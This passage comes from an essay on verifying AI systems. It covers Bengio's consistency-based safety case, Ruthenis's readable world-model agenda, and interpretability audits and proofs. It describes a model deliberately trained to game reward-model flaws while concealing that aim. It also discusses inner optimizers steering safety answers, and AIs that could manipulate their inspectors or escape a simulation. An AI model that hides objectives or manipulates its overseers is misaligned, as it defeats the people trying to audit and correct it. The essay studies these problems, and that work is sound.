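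The 2026 safety case also argues that the probabilities the Predictor gives to the Explainer's statements have to be consistent with the final answer. In the earlier bank example, a 30% chance of hidden losses led to a 17% chance of failure. To announce 4% instead, the Predictor would have to change the figures behind the 17%, because training penalises the contradiction. It could lower the probability of hidden losses from 30% to about 2%, but then it would also have to give matching answers about the auditor's complaints, the missing documents and everything else that points to hidden losses.

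Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that no sentence expresses. An inner optimizer might use those beliefs to steer the answers to safety questions while giving sensible explanations everywhere else. They reply that such an optimizer would either reveal itself in the explanations or have to keep up a coordinated pattern of false answers, which they already treat as rare in their bound on dangerous Predictors. They therefore claim that their guarantees "do not require ELK [eliciting latent knowledge] to be solved in full".

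This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee depend heavily on the bound. Requiring consistent explanations penalises isolated lies, but it penalises a false belief much less if that belief fits with everything else the Predictor has learned. If the bound is too loose to be useful, the guarantee has no separate check on what the network represents, and the unsolved part of the problem becomes important again.

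### A world model that people can read

Ruthenis thinks inspection could succeed if people tried to read less of the AI. In an earlier essay, he argues that they don't need to read its goals, plans or habits if they can read its world model completely. They could then find the diamond itself in the model instead of relying on what a camera will show. He lists several uses for a readable world model. Developers could point the AI's existing goals at the right concepts, or discard everything except the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, so that no goals from the original AI survived. They could also keep the world model alone and consult it as an oracle. Once extracted, it would stop improving, but people could still study what it contained.

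He gives two reasons to expect a readable model. First, according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world is structured so that certain concepts, such as "tree", summarize a lot of detail with little loss. Different minds should therefore arrive at similar concepts. Second, many parts of an AI have to use its world model, so the model's contents should follow a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole model, much as breaking a cipher reveals every message written in it.

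The essay includes evidence against this. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model talked about the tower as though it were there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. Similarly, changing a fact about cheese didn't change what the model said about particular cheeses. In a tidy store of facts, each edit would have carried over to the related answers. Ruthenis expects more capable systems to be more unified, since they have to combine knowledge from distant fields to plan well, but that remains a prediction.

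Several commenters thought that he might find concepts like chairs and trees in a model but not the concepts that matter most. One pointed out that a model may contain several rough matches for a concept like "human values", or none, depending on how training went. Another was confident about finding physical objects but pessimistic about values, because the known methods for learning values leave too much undetermined. This is a serious objection to using the model to align an agent, but a weaker one to the oracle proposal, which depends more on facts about banks than on a definition of the good.

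Inspecting the AI may also come too late. Ruthenis himself warns that an AI that can model its own mind well may be close to being able to manipulate the people or tools that inspect it. The period when inspection is safe might then be short and hard to recognize.

### Building a world model with no agent on top

In his 2025 agenda, Ruthenis proposes building a model that is readable from the start and has no decision-maker attached, instead of extracting one from a finished AI. The method is again compression. A program searches for the shortest description of a large dataset, measuring length in a language people understand, such as Python. If Python is a poor language for describing the world, the description can define a better one, but every definition adds to the length. Defining a neural network would add a lot, because each of its weights counts. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest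 description to build up new concepts in small steps that a person could follow.

He estimated that a small group of researchers might manage this in three to five years, and offered rewards of $5 to $100 to anyone who found an important flaw. He considered the theory for learning a single concept well developed, but said he had only a conceptual understanding of how to recognize the same concept in a different form, and almost nothing on how to sort raw data into suitable examples. These problems depend on each other, because learning concepts requires data that has already been sorted using concepts.

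Critics doubt that a description in code would be easy to read, because the visual world is complicated in any language. They argue that five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names would be only somewhat clearer than an image classifier with 100 million weights. Ruthenis answers that good structure would let people go straight to the part they need, as programmers do in a large codebase. Other commenters fear that a powerful new way of modelling the world would soon be built into an agent, as language models were. Ruthenis plans to share the riskiest details only with people he trusts.

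The commenter who raised the regress wasn't satisfied by readability either. The exchange with Ruthenis that followed is the most direct debate about whether a world model needs a safe oracle to check it. One of Ruthenis's defences was that people who want medical technology can train the model on physics and biology and leave agents out of the data. The commenter answered that agents emerge from physics and biology and also influence which observations people record, so removing every trace of them might make the model badly unreliable.

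Ruthenis also argued that a simulated agent escaping its simulation is a modelling error like any other, so a process good enough to correct ordinary errors should correct this one. The commenter pointed out that some agents would try to influence their simulators even in a perfectly accurate model, because some real people would do so. Ruthenis replied that a good model doesn't have to run such people in detail. Just as we can compute the sine of x without adding up x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 and so on forever, a model could go straight to a summary of what people will do without simulating their thoughts.

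That reply is plausible for a crowd of depositors but less convincing for one clever treasurer, whose next lie may depend on details that a summary leaves out. The most effective defence is the sealed box that releases only checked proofs, and it works because the box answers a much narrower range of questions than an oracle would.

### How far audits and proofs have got

The best-known test of whether people can find a hidden goal in a large model is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers. They invented 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and the model learned to aim for high scores without revealing that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three identified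 the hidden objective using the model's internal features, its behaviour and its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not identify it.

The result supports the critics' claim that behaviour alone is poor evidence, and it shows that inspection can do better. But the teams were looking for a fault that was certainly there. If all four had found nothing, the model would still have had its objective. Some of their success also came from searching the training data, which included documents describing the flaws, and there would be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident.

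Present tools also miss much of what a network does. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI broke part of GPT-4's internal activity down into 16 million features. When they replaced that activity with a reconstruction built from the features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, lists such reconstruction errors as an unsolved problem. A partial view of a network can be enough to find a fault, but a guarantee that there is none has to account for what the features leave out.

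Proofs about trained networks have so far covered only tiny models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with a single attention layer that pick out the largest number in a short list. They used 102 proof strategies to prove lower limits on the networks' accuracy. The better they understood how a network worked, the shorter they could make the proof. But small errors with no recognizable pattern accumulated across the steps of the computation, which weakened the limits.

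A task like this is small enough to check by brute force. Four numbers between 0 and 63 can form 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million, and a computer can try them all. An oracle that reads 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, so checking it would take a proof based on understanding how it works. The proof would also need an exact statement to prove. For the list task, that statement is "the output is the largest number in the list". But nobody can compute the correct probability that a bank will fail, so nobody can yet write an exact claim that an oracle's answer is close to it.
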